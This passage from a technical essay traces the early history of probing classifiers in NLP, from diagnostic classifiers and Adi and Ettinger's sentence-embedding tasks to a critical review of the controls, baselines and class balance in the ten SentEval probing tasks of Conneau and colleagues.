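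The F1 scores somewhat overstate how well the translation encoders did, because they cover only trees with the same number of words as the sentence. The translation encoders produced such a tree for fewer than half of the 2,416 test sentences. The part-of-speech figures come from an even easier set of 569 sentences, averaging 12.5 words compared with 23.5 in the full test set. Edit distance covers almost every sentence, and on that measure too the translation encoders came much closer to the parser than to the autoencoders.

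Most kinds of error were one to three times as common with the translation encoders as with the parser. The exception was a wrong part of speech that led to a wrong phrase, which caused more than 16 times as many bracket errors as with the parser. In one example, the decoder labelled "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition and left a prepositional phrase out of the tree.

### Diagnostic classifiers and nested arithmetic

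A group in Amsterdam came to linear probes through a different question. In *Diagnostic Classifiers*, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) asked how a network handles phrases inside phrases. Natural language has too many other complications, so they used arithmetic written out in words, such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )", which means 2. Their network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM that has gates but no separate context vector, with only 15 hidden units. After training on expressions with up to seven numbers, it also gave fairly accurate answers for longer ones.

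There are at least two ways to work out such an expression from left to right. An example is (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), read only as far as the 3.

- A recursive strategy solves each bracket separately. It has put the 5 aside and now holds 2 − 3 = −1.
- A cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole expression. It holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, because the minus sign before the bracket reverses the signs inside.

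The two strategies therefore produce different values at almost every step. Veldhoen and colleagues trained one linear model to predict the recursive values from the GRU's hidden states and another to predict the cumulative values. They called these models diagnostic classifiers, although predicting a running total is strictly regression. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one.

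The cumulative strategy also has to track whether to add or subtract the next number. In the extended version of the study, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema report that a diagnostic classifier predicted the operation with at least 98% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers, and 93% for nine.

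The match was not exact. The running total implied by the hidden states changed smoothly at every symbol, whereas the true total stays constant and then jumps. The classifiers also did badly on expressions that nest to the right, like (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). In 2016 the researchers thought this fitted the cumulative strategy, since such expressions seem to put more strain on memory. A year later they took the same result as evidence against it, because the strategy stores signs as brackets open but never needs to look them up again in a right-nested expression. They concluded that the GRU follows something close to the cumulative strategy, with differences they could not yet explain.

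This experiment used probes to test a hypothesis about a procedure, while the translation studies had tested only for properties of the input. Its motivation was also different. Researchers had been plotting the activity of single units to find ones that, for example, switch on inside quotation marks. Hupkes and colleagues tried this on their GRU and found a few suggestive units but nothing conclusive. A classifier can detect information spread over many units, and it gives a quantitative result.

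Hupkes and colleagues argued for linear models on grounds similar to Alain and Bengio's. Because the GRU's hidden state feeds directly into a linear output, they thought it reasonable to expect that a linear model could extract what the network had computed. They thought the network's gates might need a more complex probe, but warned that such a probe could infer features the network does not use.

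### Word structure in translation encoders

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, returned to translation to study morphology, the way words change form to mark features such as number or gender. They trained LSTM systems with attention on transcripts of TED talks, froze them, and trained classifiers to predict each word's tags from the encoder's vector for that word. They predicted both part-of-speech tags and full morphological tags, and their Arabic data had 1,969 of the latter.

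Their probe had a hidden layer. They argued that a non-linear classifier should be able to extract useful information from good vectors. They also tried a linear probe, which scored lower but showed similar trends. The same five researchers used a linear classifier in a follow-up, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), and the translation encoders again beat the majority baseline every time.

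The largest effect in the 2017 study came from how the system represented words. Some systems used one vector for each whole word, while others built the vector from the word's letters. For Arabic-to-English systems, the probe's accuracy on part of speech was 80.3% with whole words and 93.7% with letters. For German, it rose from 87.7% to 94.6%. Letters helped most with words that had not occurred in training, where accuracy on Arabic parts of speech rose by 37.6 percentage points in one system. That makes sense because Arabic writes "the" as the prefix "Al-" and marks many plurals with a suffix.

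In two-layer encoders, the probe did better on the first layer than on the second in every language tested, even though adding the second layer improved the translations. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that lower layers mainly represent word structure and higher ones meaning. The part-of-speech results agree with those of Shi and colleagues but differ from the trend in ResNet-50, where probes did best on the last block.

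Belinkov and colleagues paired the same Arabic sentences with translations into English, German and Hebrew to test whether a system learns more about Arabic word structure when it translates into a language with similar structure. The encoder trained to produce English, which has little morphology, gave the best tagging results, followed by German and then Hebrew, the closest relative of Arabic. The English system also produced the best translations, so it may have been the best-trained network. But translation quality can't be the full explanation, because an Arabic autoencoder reproduced its input almost perfectly and still gave worse tagging results than the translation encoders. The weakness of autoencoders in the earlier study was therefore not just a side effect of using linear probes.

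### Who cited whom

Shi and colleagues presented their work in early November 2016, about a month after Alain and Bengio's vision paper appeared, and did not cite it. Veldhoen and colleagues, the Amsterdam group, presented theirs on 9 December and cited no other probing study from language or vision. By November 2017, Hupkes and colleagues compared their method to that of Adi and colleagues, but still did not mention Alain and Bengio.

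There is also no sign that the language research influenced the vision work. The 2018 version of the vision paper cites none of the language studies. In it, Alain and Bengio point out that a probe could predict labels other than the network's own and suggest recurrent networks for future work, both of which language researchers had already tried by 2016.

A missing citation does not rule out all influence. ICLR in April 2017 included both a main conference paper by Adi and colleagues and Alain and Bengio's workshop poster, so from then on researchers in either field could easily have come across the other field's work. The 2015 studies and the August 2016 preprint predate the conference, so this doubt does not apply to them.

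The evidence of continuity within language research is better. Marco Baroni co-wrote both the 2015 study of countries and cities and the 2018 paper by Conneau and colleagues. Yonatan Belinkov worked on the August 2016 preprint and then led the study of morphology.

### How the names merged

For several years the method had no common name. Köhn wrote of evaluation by classification tasks, and Shi and colleagues of predicting syntactic labels. Adi and colleagues introduced "auxiliary prediction tasks", which emphasizes the labels, while "diagnostic classifier" emphasizes the trained model. The word "probing" has at least two sources. Alain and Bengio called their classifiers probes, and Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik used "probing" in the title of a 2016 workshop paper on sentence embeddings. Because "probe" is an ordinary English verb, the later popularity of "probing" is weak evidence that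 anyone borrowed the idea from vision research.

Researchers were still using different names for the method in 2018. Conneau and colleagues used "probing" in their title, and Zhang and Bowman used "auxiliary" in theirs. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied how language models match verbs to their subjects. They described the work of Adi and of Conneau as using "some auxiliary task", then called their own approach diagnostic classification in the next paragraph.

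Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used "probe" for all of these classifiers. They listed the work of Shi, of Ettinger, and of Alain and Bengio together as "early probing papers" that used linear functions. They may not have been the first to connect the vision and language work, but by then language researchers were treating the two as one literature. Hewitt and Liang also cited Alain and Bengio for the argument that a probe should be simple, but reported that by 2019 MLP probes were at least as popular as linear ones.

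## How were sentence embeddings first probed?

Two studies from August 2016 set the pattern for probing sentence embeddings. Adi and colleagues tested whether an embedding preserves a sentence's length, its words and their order. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik tested whether an embedding preserves who did what to whom.

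### Three tasks on Wikipedia sentences

Adi and colleagues mainly compared a bag of vectors with the final output of an LSTM autoencoder. They trained both on the same million Wikipedia sentences and made each in five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 dimensions, so neither the training text nor the embedding size can explain a difference between the two.

For the probes, Adi and colleagues took 200,000 of the sentences used to train the encoders, with 150,000 for training the probes, 25,000 for tuning and 25,000 for testing. They deliberately reused these sentences to test each encoder on what were presumably its best embeddings. The scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on new text.

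In the length task, the probe receives only the sentence embedding and chooses one of eight bands, from 5–8 words up to 34–70.

In the word-content task, the probe also receives the vector of one word and predicts whether that word is in the sentence. In half the examples, the word is absent. If these absent words came from the whole vocabulary, the probe could learn which words are usually present and ignore the sentence. Adi and colleagues found that this happened, so they chose absent words only from those paired with another sentence that did contain them.

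In the word-order task, the probe receives the sentence's embedding and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicts which word comes first. Each pair occurs once in each order, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

A linear probe would be useless for word order. Write s for the sentence embedding and w₁ and w₂ for the two word vectors. A linear probe would compute

score = a·s + b·w₁ + c·w₂ + bias

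where a, b and c are lists of weights. Swapping the two words changes the score by (b − c)·(w₁ − w₂), and s has dropped out. For any two words, such a probe would favour the same order in every sentence. In the content task it would likewise rank the candidate words identically for every sentence. The probe has to combine the word with the sentence, and that takes a hidden layer.

Adi and colleagues tried probes with one, two and three layers and settled on an MLP with one hidden layer as wide as its input. For the order task with the largest embeddings, the probe had 3,000 inputs, 3,000 hidden units and about nine million weights between them, and was trained on 300,000 examples. To limit memorisation, they used dropout, randomly ignoring 80% of the hidden units at each training step.

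### What the probes recovered

Classifiers trained on the LSTM embeddings predicted sentence length with 82% to 87% accuracy once the embeddings had enough dimensions. Those trained on averaged word embeddings reached 45% to 65%, far above the 20.1% baseline. Adi and colleagues had not expected an average to preserve length at all. *Analysis of Bag-of-n-grams Representation's Properties Based on Textual Reconstruction* (2018) has similar figures from a later test, with 90% for a recurrent encoder and 66% for a bag of single words.

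The largest LSTM embeddings reached 91% accuracy on word order, with little improvement beyond 500 dimensions. Averaged word vectors reached 70%, which is odd because averaging discards word order.

On word content, averages of 100 or 300 dimensions beat the LSTM by a wide margin. A rough calculation shows why averages do well. If all word vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions in d dimensions, each word in an n-word sentence adds 1/n to the dot product of its own vector with the average. The other words add random noise, and the word's own contribution is about √(d/(n − 1)) times as large as the typical noise. With 300 dimensions, that ratio is about 4 for a 20-word sentence and 2.3 for a 60-word one. In *Capturing Word Order in Averaging Based Sentence Embeddings*, Lee, Camacho Collados and colleagues cite a result by Arora and others that the words of a sentence can be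 recovered from the average almost perfectly.

The calculation also predicts that longer sentences are harder, and accuracy fell roughly in line with sentence length for every encoder. It predicts that more dimensions help, but the averaged word vectors did worse above 300 dimensions, and the LSTM's score on word content peaked at 750 dimensions and then fell.

Adi and colleagues suggested that the LSTM's scores fell because of its decoder. The autoencoder kept getting better at reproducing sentences as its size increased, so perhaps the largest decoder was good enough at guessing words that the encoder no longer had to preserve them all. This is possible, but the scores also fell for a bag of vectors, which has no decoder. The probe may be part of the reason, because going from 750 to 1,000 dimensions nearly doubles the weights in its hidden layer while the number of training examples stays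 the same.

In a follow-up, *Analysis of sentence embedding models using prediction tasks in natural language processing* (2017), the same five researchers report that word frequency and the distance between two words also affect how well an embedding preserves content and order.

### Why an average reveals a sentence's length

Vocabulary could explain the length scores, since long sentences may contain more words like "which" or "although" and the average might reflect that. To test this, Adi and colleagues replaced the real words with random ones. The probe could still predict length from the averages, so word choice can't be the main explanation.

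The better explanation is the norm, meaning the length of the vector itself, written ‖s‖. Averages of many word vectors have smaller norms than averages of few. Suppose a sentence has n words whose vectors w₁ to wₙ are independent, vary around zero and have an average squared norm of L². The embedding is

s = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Its squared norm is the dot product of s with itself, which multiplies every word vector by every other:

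‖s‖² = (1/n²) × (the sum of wᵢ·wⱼ over all i and j)

When i and j are different words, wᵢ·wⱼ is as likely to be positive as negative and averages out to zero. That leaves the n terms in which a word meets itself, each worth L² on average. So the average of ‖s‖² is nL²/n² = L²/n, and the typical norm is

‖s‖ ≈ L/√n

Quadrupling the number of words therefore halves the norm. If L is 1, the norm is about 0.45 for a sentence of 5 words and about 0.22 for one of 20 words.

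The formula also suggests that the averages did not score higher because long sentences have such similar norms. The band from 5 to 8 words covers norms from 0.45 down to 0.35, but the band from 30 to 33 words covers only 0.183 to 0.174. Random variation between sentences can easily move a long one into the wrong band.

The sum of the word vectors would reveal sentence length just as well as their average, because its norm would grow in proportion to √n, where n is the number of words. In the 2018 bag-of-n-grams study, the norm did increase with sentence length.

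Real word vectors vary around a mean that is not exactly zero. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) work out the effect of a shared non-zero mean μ. The average of n word vectors is then μ plus noise that shrinks as 1/√n, so its norm falls towards ‖μ‖ instead of zero. Embeddings of long texts also point in nearly the same direction, whatever the texts are about. In their simulation, μ has a norm of 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. With these values, their formula gives a cosine similarity of about 0.38 for two unrelated 25-word texts and 0.71 for two unrelated 100-word texts.

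This still causes errors in research. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined a finding by one of them that conservative Reddit users had started to write more alike after late 2022. The finding relied on the average similarity between embeddings, each made by averaging a transformer's output vectors. When they swapped every comment for a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained. The effect depends on the encoder, and length barely affected one of the three they tested.

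### Can a linear probe read the norm?

A linear probe cannot compute an embedding's norm because it can only compute a weighted sum of the components s₁, s₂, …, and the squared norm is the sum of their squares. An MLP can approximate the norm because the outputs of two ReLU units, one receiving s₁ and the other −s₁, add up to |s₁|. The sum of these absolute values over all dimensions rises and falls with the norm.

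A linear probe would learn nothing about length in an idealised case where, for sentences of any given length, an embedding s is exactly as likely as its opposite, −s. Reversing the sign of every weight in the probe would then leave its average loss unchanged. Because the loss is convex, it can't be any higher halfway between the original and reversed weights, where every weight is zero. The best linear probe would therefore always predict the most common length band.

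A linear probe can recover some information about sentence length from averages of real word vectors. When Conneau and colleagues repeated the length task in 2018 with six length bands and different word vectors, a linear probe on the averages scored 54.8% and an MLP probe scored 66.6%, against a majority baseline of 20%. The MLP would be expected to do better if the norm holds part of the length information, but the norm can't explain why the linear probe did so well. Punctuation is one plausible reason. If every sentence ends in a single full stop, the full stop's vector makes up 1/n of the average. That share shrinks as sentences get longer, and a linear probe can measure it with a weighted sum.

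### How can an average preserve word order?

The probe in the order task receives two word vectors along with the sentence embedding, and it can often guess their order from the words alone, since "the" tends to come early in an English sentence and a full stop comes last. Adi and colleagues therefore removed the embedding and trained the probe on only the two word vectors. Compared with the probe that also received an averaged embedding, accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points, so most of that probe's 20 points above chance came from general patterns in English rather than from the embedding. Compared with the probe that received an LSTM embedding, the drop was large, so LSTM embeddings do preserve the order of words in the particular sentence.

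Adi and colleagues suggest that the remaining 3 points come from subtler patterns, in which the presence of some words changes the likely order of others. For example, "dog" is more likely to come after "bitten" if the sentence also contains "by", and an average preserves the presence of "by".

I find this control more valuable than the headline scores.

Without it, a reader could reasonably conclude from the 70% that averaging preserves some word order. The result also shows that a 50% baseline can be too low even when the labels are perfectly balanced, because the probe can still use information about the words themselves.

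### Shuffled sentences

In another control, Adi and colleagues shuffled the words of every sentence and repeated all three tasks without retraining the encoders. With averaged word vectors, accuracy on the order task fell to chance, as expected, because shuffling removes the regularities of English word order. The other two scores stayed the same because an average doesn't depend on the order of the words.

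The LSTM autoencoder's scores barely changed either, apart from a small drop on word order. It had not been trained on these shuffled sentences, so its good scores on ordinary sentences are also less likely to have come from memorising them. The decoder became much worse at reproducing sentences, and with 1,000 dimensions the autoencoder's BLEU score fell from 32.5 to 8.2. Adi and colleagues concluded that most of the autoencoder's information about English is in the decoder. An encoder that treats a sentence as little more than a list of words would also fit Shi and colleagues' finding that probes on autoencoders did badly on voice and tense.

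Skip-thought embeddings were more sensitive to shuffling.

| Skip-thought embeddings | Length | Word content | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 82.1% | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| Shuffled sentences | 68.2% | 76.4% | 76.5% |

The drop of almost 14 points on length is the clearest evidence, since shuffling a sentence doesn't change its number of words. The skip-thought encoder apparently relies on normal English word order even to encode length. The smaller drop on word order is harder to interpret, because shuffling also removes the general word-order patterns that the probe could use.

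### Who did what to whom

A sentence embedding could pass all three of these tests and still not reliably distinguish a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog across different phrasings. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to test composition, the process of building a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts. They compared their approach to neuroscience studies that use classifiers to decode brain activity, and also cited Gupta and colleagues' 2015 study of countries and cities.

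Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) argued that natural sentences contain too many accidental clues, so the sentences used for probing should come from a generator that controls their structure. In one of their proposed tasks, a classifier must decide from a sentence's embedding whether "professor" is the agent of "recommend", meaning the one who does the recommending. "The professor recommended the student" is a positive example and "the student recommended the professor" is a negative one. Both contain the same words, so the classifier can't tell them apart by which words are present.

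Word order alone is not enough either. In "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher", "the school" comes right before "recommended", but the professor does the recommending.

Ettinger and colleagues proposed testing negation by moving "not" around the sentence, because merely detecting the word would be too easy. For example, the professor recommends the researcher in "the professor that did not like the school recommended the researcher" but not in "the professor that liked the school did not recommend the researcher." They published no scores for this task in 2016.

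The experiments they did run were small, with 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences. The probe was logistic regression, which is linear. Two of the three encoders averaged word vectors, one using GloVe and the other Paragram, and the third was skip-thought.

| Task | GloVe average | Paragram average | Skip-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain "school"? | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
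| Does it mention a human? | 99.9% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| Is the school the agent? | 47.98% | 48.57% | 91.15% |

In the second task, none of the human nouns in the test sentences occurred in training, so the probe had to generalise from words like "professor" to other human nouns. In the third, every sentence contained "school", either as the agent or as the patient, the one acted on.

The averages scored at chance on the third task, as they had to if the data were sound, because "the school recommended the professor" and "the professor recommended the school" have exactly the same average. A score well above 50% would have meant that some other word revealed the answer, as common word-order patterns did in the Wikipedia data.

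Skip-thought scored 91%, but on sentences that varied only between active and passive. Ettinger and colleagues warned that a simple word-order rule could solve the task.

Two years later, a larger study by Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (2018), supported the warning. They added relative clauses and used several nouns and verbs instead of just "school". They tested the probe only on noun-verb pairs absent from its training data. Because the word being tested now varied, they needed an MLP probe, which received an arbitrary code for each word instead of the word's vector. Chance accuracy was 50% on each task.

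| Encoder | Word order | Semantic role | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of vectors | 55.0% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Autoencoder trained on noisy input | 92.9% | 63.7% | 99.0% |
| Skip-thought, forward only | 93.2% | 62.3% | 96.6% |
| Skip-thought, both directions | 88.7% | 63.2% | 74.7% |
| BiLSTM-max trained on inference | 86.4% | 50.1% | 97.2% |

Skip-thought's score on semantic roles fell from 91% to about 63%. Several things changed at once, so the new sentence structures may not explain the whole drop. But the same embeddings scored around 90% on word order, so information about which word came first was not enough to identify who did what.

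The task was to decide whether a given verb was negated in a sentence with two verbs and one "not". Ettinger and colleagues inserted adverbs so that "not" was not always next to its verb, but the high scores may also have a simple cause, since a network could still succeed by attaching "not" to the next verb it reads. The bidirectional skip-thought encoder's lower score fits this explanation, because its backward half reaches the verb before the "not". That encoder also had only half as many dimensions for each direction, which could have lowered its score.

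### What the 2016 studies left open

Adi and colleagues tested only surface properties and left grammar and meaning for future work. Ettinger and colleagues had a more ambitious plan, but in 2016 they evaluated encoders on only one task that required composition, and none of those encoders was an LSTM.

Neither study could isolate the effect of the training objective. Adi and colleagues trained their LSTMs only as autoencoders, and the skip-thought encoder they borrowed differed from them in training text, architecture and size (4,800 dimensions). A fair comparison would require training the same encoder on the same sentences for several tasks.

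Some of the task scores were also hard to attribute to the sentence embedding, because the probe received word vectors as well. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues changed the word-content task so that the probe receives only the sentence embedding. Researchers still use the 2018 versions of the length and word-content tasks on large language models, for example in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026).

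Neither team probed an untrained encoder. An LSTM's final state depends on word order even with random weights, so it is unknown how much of the 91% on word order came from training.

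## What do the ten probing tasks of Conneau et al. test?

The ten tasks test whether a probe can recover simple facts about a sentence from its embedding alone. Two concern the sentence's words, three its structure, and five its meaning, such as whether the action is in the past. In three of the ten, the probe has to detect whether a program has altered the sentence.

Conneau and colleagues wanted tasks that researchers could run on any sentence encoder. They followed four rules:

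- The probe receives one sentence embedding and nothing else.
- Each task has a large training set, so that researchers can use probes with many weights in case the embedding encodes a property non-linearly.
- The data control for cues that would give the answer away, such as particular words or the length of the sentence.
- The tasks cover a wide range of linguistic properties.

Conneau and colleagues restricted the probe to one embedding, so they had to change Adi's word-content task, which had needed an MLP probe. They moved the word from the input to the label, so the probe has to identify which of 1,000 chosen words the sentence contains. A linear probe can do this because it has a separate row of weights for each word. This is the one task for which they report only logistic regression, because it consistently beat their MLP probes. Those had at most 200 hidden units, which may be too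 few to tell 1,000 words apart.

Conneau and colleagues don't claim that the ten tasks are exhaustive. For example, no task tests whether a sentence embedding encodes who did what to whom, or which verb a "not" belongs to. Ettinger and colleagues had considered these two questions the most important for testing composition.

### Sentences from novels

All the sentences come from the Toronto Book Corpus, a large collection of novels, and have between 5 and 28 words. Each task has 100,000 training sentences, 10,000 validation sentences for choosing the probe's settings, and 10,000 test sentences. The grammatical labels come from the Stanford Parser, which assigns each word a part of speech and works out the sentence's parse tree.

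The sentences in the tasks come from novels, which affects their vocabulary. The word-content task uses the 1,000 words ranked between 2,000 and 3,000 by frequency in the corpus. The list of these words in Hugging Face's *Linguistic Probing Benchmark from SentEval* (2020), a script for loading the data, includes "werewolf", "fangs", "dagger" and many first names. Conneau and colleagues trained their translation encoders on proceedings of the European Parliament, which have little in common with novels. They trained their skip-thought encoder on other sentences from the same novels, which may have given it an advantage.

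### The ten tasks

The human bound in the last column is an estimate of the best score one could reasonably expect.

| Group | Task | What the probe predicts | Example | Control | Human bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | SentLen | Length, in 6 bands | A sentence of 22 words: fifth band | None described | 100% |
| Surface | WC | Which of 1,000 words occurs | "Helen took a pen from her purse and wrote something…": "wrote" | Only one of the 1,000 words occurs in each sentence | 100% |
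| Syntactic | BShift | Intact, or two neighbouring words swapped | "This new was information": swapped | None described | 98.0% |
| Syntactic | TreeDepth | Depth of the parse tree, from 5 to 12 | A long list followed by "were my business": 5 | Sampling that separates depth from length | 84.0% |
| Syntactic | TopConst | Sequence of top-level phrases, in 20 classes | "Slowly he lowered his head toward mine": adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase | None described | 84.0% |
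| Semantic | Tense | Main verb past or present | "The hobbits waited patiently": past | Training and test sets share no target verb forms | 85.0% |
| Semantic | SubjNum | Subject singular or plural | "The hobbits waited patiently": plural | No shared target nouns | 88.0% |
| Semantic | ObjNum | Direct object singular or plural | "Slowly he lowered his head toward mine": singular | No shared target nouns | 86.5% |
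| Semantic | SOMO (semantic odd man out) | Intact, or one noun or verb replaced | "…if it was real or a spoonful", originally "ploy": replaced | The new word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as common as the original pairs | 81.2% |
| Semantic | CoordInv (coordination inversion) | Intact, or two clauses swapped | "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories": swapped | Clauses balanced for length | 85.0% |

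Tree depth is the number of steps from the top of the parse tree to its deepest word. Long sentences usually have deeper trees, but the example in the table has 22 words and punctuation marks and a depth of only 5, because the items in its list are side by side rather than nested. TopConst uses only the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree, with one class for each of the 19 most common sequences and another for all the rest.

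Four of the tasks come directly from earlier work. SentLen and WC are versions of tasks by Adi and colleagues, though SentLen uses six length bands instead of eight. TopConst and Tense come from Shi and colleagues. For Tense, Conneau and colleagues kept any target verb form from appearing in both the training and test sets, so that a probe couldn't memorise that "waited" is past. They couldn't tell whether Shi and colleagues had done the same. They name no earlier source for the other six tasks, although BShift replaces Adi and colleagues' word-order task.

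Conneau and colleagues acknowledge that the line between syntactic and semantic tasks is "somewhat arbitrary". They count tense and number as semantic because an encoder that treats words as whole units cannot detect an ending such as "-ed" or "-s", so it has to rely on what the sentence describes. But these tasks also require identifying the main verb or its subject, which is syntactic. A high overall score on the five "semantic" tasks is therefore weak evidence that an encoder captures meaning.

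### How well do the controls work?

Conneau and colleagues ran several baselines that do not use embeddings, and the results indicate which cues remain in the data. One baseline predicts the label from sentence length alone. Two others are Naive Bayes classifiers, one of which adds up the evidence from individual words, while the other also includes pairs of neighbouring words.

| Task | Most common label | Length only | Single words | Words and pairs |
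|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeDepth | 17.9% | 18.1% | 24.1% | 24.6% |
| TopConst | 5.0% | 9.3% | 41.9% | 53.0% |
| BShift | 50.0% | 50.6% | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| Tense | 50.0% | 56.5% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| SubjNum | 50.0% | 50.3% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| ObjNum | 50.0% | 50.1% | 64.0% | 65.4% |
| SOMO | 50.0% | 50.2% | 38.0% | 39.9% |
| CoordInv | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 55.7% |

The sampling for TreeDepth successfully controlled for sentence length, since a classifier given only length does no better than always choosing the most common label. Length helps a little with Tense and TopConst, for which Conneau and colleagues describe no such control.

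The word-based scores for Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum are well above 50%, even though the test set contains no target words from the training set, because the other words in the sentence indicate the answer. When the main verb is in the past tense, the other verbs usually are too, and the classifier learned to associate words such as "lied" and "announced" with the past. In 95.2% of the Tense test sentences, the correct tense is also the most common one in the sentence. The corresponding figures are 75.9% for SubjNum and 78.7% for ObjNum.

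This is a serious weakness in Tense. An embedding that recorded only the most common tense in each sentence could score about 95% without encoding which verb is the main one, because the most common tense differs from the main verb's tense in only about 480 of the 10,000 test sentences. SubjNum and ObjNum each have more than 2,000 such sentences, so they better test whether an embedding distinguishes the subject or object from other nouns. Reporting accuracy separately for the sentences in which the two answers differ would solve much of the problem without new data.

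The scores on SOMO are oddly far below chance. Conneau and colleagues take them as confirmation that simple word-pair cues do not reveal the replaced word. But a classifier that is right only 38% of the time would be right 62% of the time if it reversed every answer, so the words do carry a signal. The likely cause is one of the controls, which ensures that no word used as a replacement in the training set is used as one in the test set. The classifier learns to associate these words with altered sentences, but in the test set they appear only as part of the original text. An embedding probe could make the same mistake, and its score would then understate how much the embedding reveals about the alteration.

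Counting unusual word pairs is enough to reach 63.8% accuracy on BShift. A probe needs to beat that score, not just the 50% expected by chance, before its result suggests that an encoder represents more than which words tend to appear next to each other.

### What the human bounds measure

For the five tasks with grammatical labels, the "human" bound is an estimate of the parser's accuracy. One author, trained in linguistics, checked the labels of 200 test sentences for each task and found that between 84% and 88% were correct. With so few sentences, each estimate could easily be off by about five percentage points, so the differences between the five bounds are too small to be meaningful.

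Roughly one label in seven is therefore wrong, but a probe can still score above the bound. Parsers tend to make the same mistakes in similar sentences, and a probe can learn to predict them. Conneau and colleagues found that an encoder trained to reproduce the same parser's trees exceeded the bound on most of these tasks, and they considered its high scores "probably an artifact".

For BShift, SOMO and CoordInv, the labels are correct by construction, since the program that altered the sentences recorded which ones it had changed. But some of the altered sentences are still good English. In one, a character "pulled out the large round onion" instead of a cork, which is as natural as the original. To estimate how often this happens, Conneau and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 1,000 sentences per task as acceptable or not.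 They took the majority opinion on each sentence as the human answer.

Conneau et al. collected at least ten judgments per sentence but discarded those of any worker who hadn't rated at least ten control sentences with 90% accuracy. This left an average of 12 judgments per sentence for BShift, but only 2.9 for CoordInv and 2.5 for SOMO, so the bounds for those two tasks depend on two or three people's judgments per sentence.

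The workers also accepted too many sentences. They accepted 62% of a set of SOMO sentences in which only 48% were originals, so they must have accepted more than a quarter of the altered ones.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the workers judged whether a sentence was acceptable, while a probe learns from 100,000 sentences labelled as altered or intact and could pick up traces of the alteration method that no reader would notice. The human bounds roughly indicate how much of each task depends on normal reading, but they are not upper limits for a probe.

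### Are the classes equal in size?

Conneau and colleagues write that every dataset has an equal number of examples of each class, but their majority baseline appears inconsistent with this for three tasks.

| Task | Classes | Expected majority score if balanced | Reported majority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 6 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| WC | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| TreeDepth | 8 | 12.5% | 17.9% |

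The majority score of 0.5% for WC means that 50 test sentences contain the same word, whereas a balanced test set would have ten per word. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) lists the largest TreeDepth class as 2.2 times the size of the smallest, which fits the majority score for that task. But it lists SentLen and WC as balanced. In that case, the reported scores of 20.0% for SentLen and 0.5% for WC would be wrong.

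Other details are inconsistent. The Hugging Face script has seven depth labels, from 5 to 11, while the paper has eight. The paper describes the length bands as equally wide, which would make each one four words wide, but a slide from the conference talk by Conneau and colleagues shows a band from 21 to 25. These discrepancies are too small to change any conclusion about encoders, but anyone using the tasks should count the classes in the files before choosing a baseline.

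### Does the size of the training set matter?

Eger and colleagues tested whether the choice of 100,000 training examples affects which encoder appears best. They took six of the ten tasks, added three others and compared seven encoders, using four kinds of classifier and training sets of between 2,000 and 100,000 sentences. The encoders' rankings changed with both the classifier and the size of the training set. Results with 2,000 and 100,000 examples agreed least with those for other sizes, and the most stable combination was logistic regression with 10,000 examples.

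This is at most weak evidence against large training sets. The two least stable sizes are the smallest and largest that Eger and colleagues tried, and a size at the end of a range naturally has less in common with the rest than one in the middle. They also warn against assuming that results are true where they agree. But given their finding, a small difference between two encoders means little unless it also appears with another classifier or training size.

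A large test set is also useful because, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out, more test data makes it easier to detect a real difference between two classifiers. With 10,000 test sentences, chance shifts a score near 50% by at most about one percentage point in 95 cases out of 100. With 1,000, the figure would be about three points.

### SentEval

Conneau and colleagues released the ten datasets as part of SentEval, a toolkit that Conneau and Kiela (2018) had designed to test sentence embeddings on downstream tasks. At the time, most researchers wrote their own evaluation code, and small differences in how they prepared the text or trained the classifier could change the results. A shared toolkit removed many of these differences.

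To use SentEval, a researcher writes one function that receives a batch of sentences and returns their embeddings. A second, optional function prepares anything the encoder needs, such as a table of word vectors. The toolkit then trains a classifier on the embeddings and reports its accuracy. Because SentEval needs only the embeddings, it works with any encoder, even one written in another programming language.

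One SentEval setting controls the number of hidden units in the classifier. Zero gives logistic regression, which is a linear probe, and any higher number gives an MLP with one hidden layer. Two papers can therefore report scores for the same task and encoder from different kinds of probe, so the scores are hard to compare unless both papers state this setting.

### Other languages and other kinds of text

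A program generates all ten datasets, so Conneau and colleagues expected them to be relatively easy to extend to other languages. Extending them turned out to require quite a few changes.

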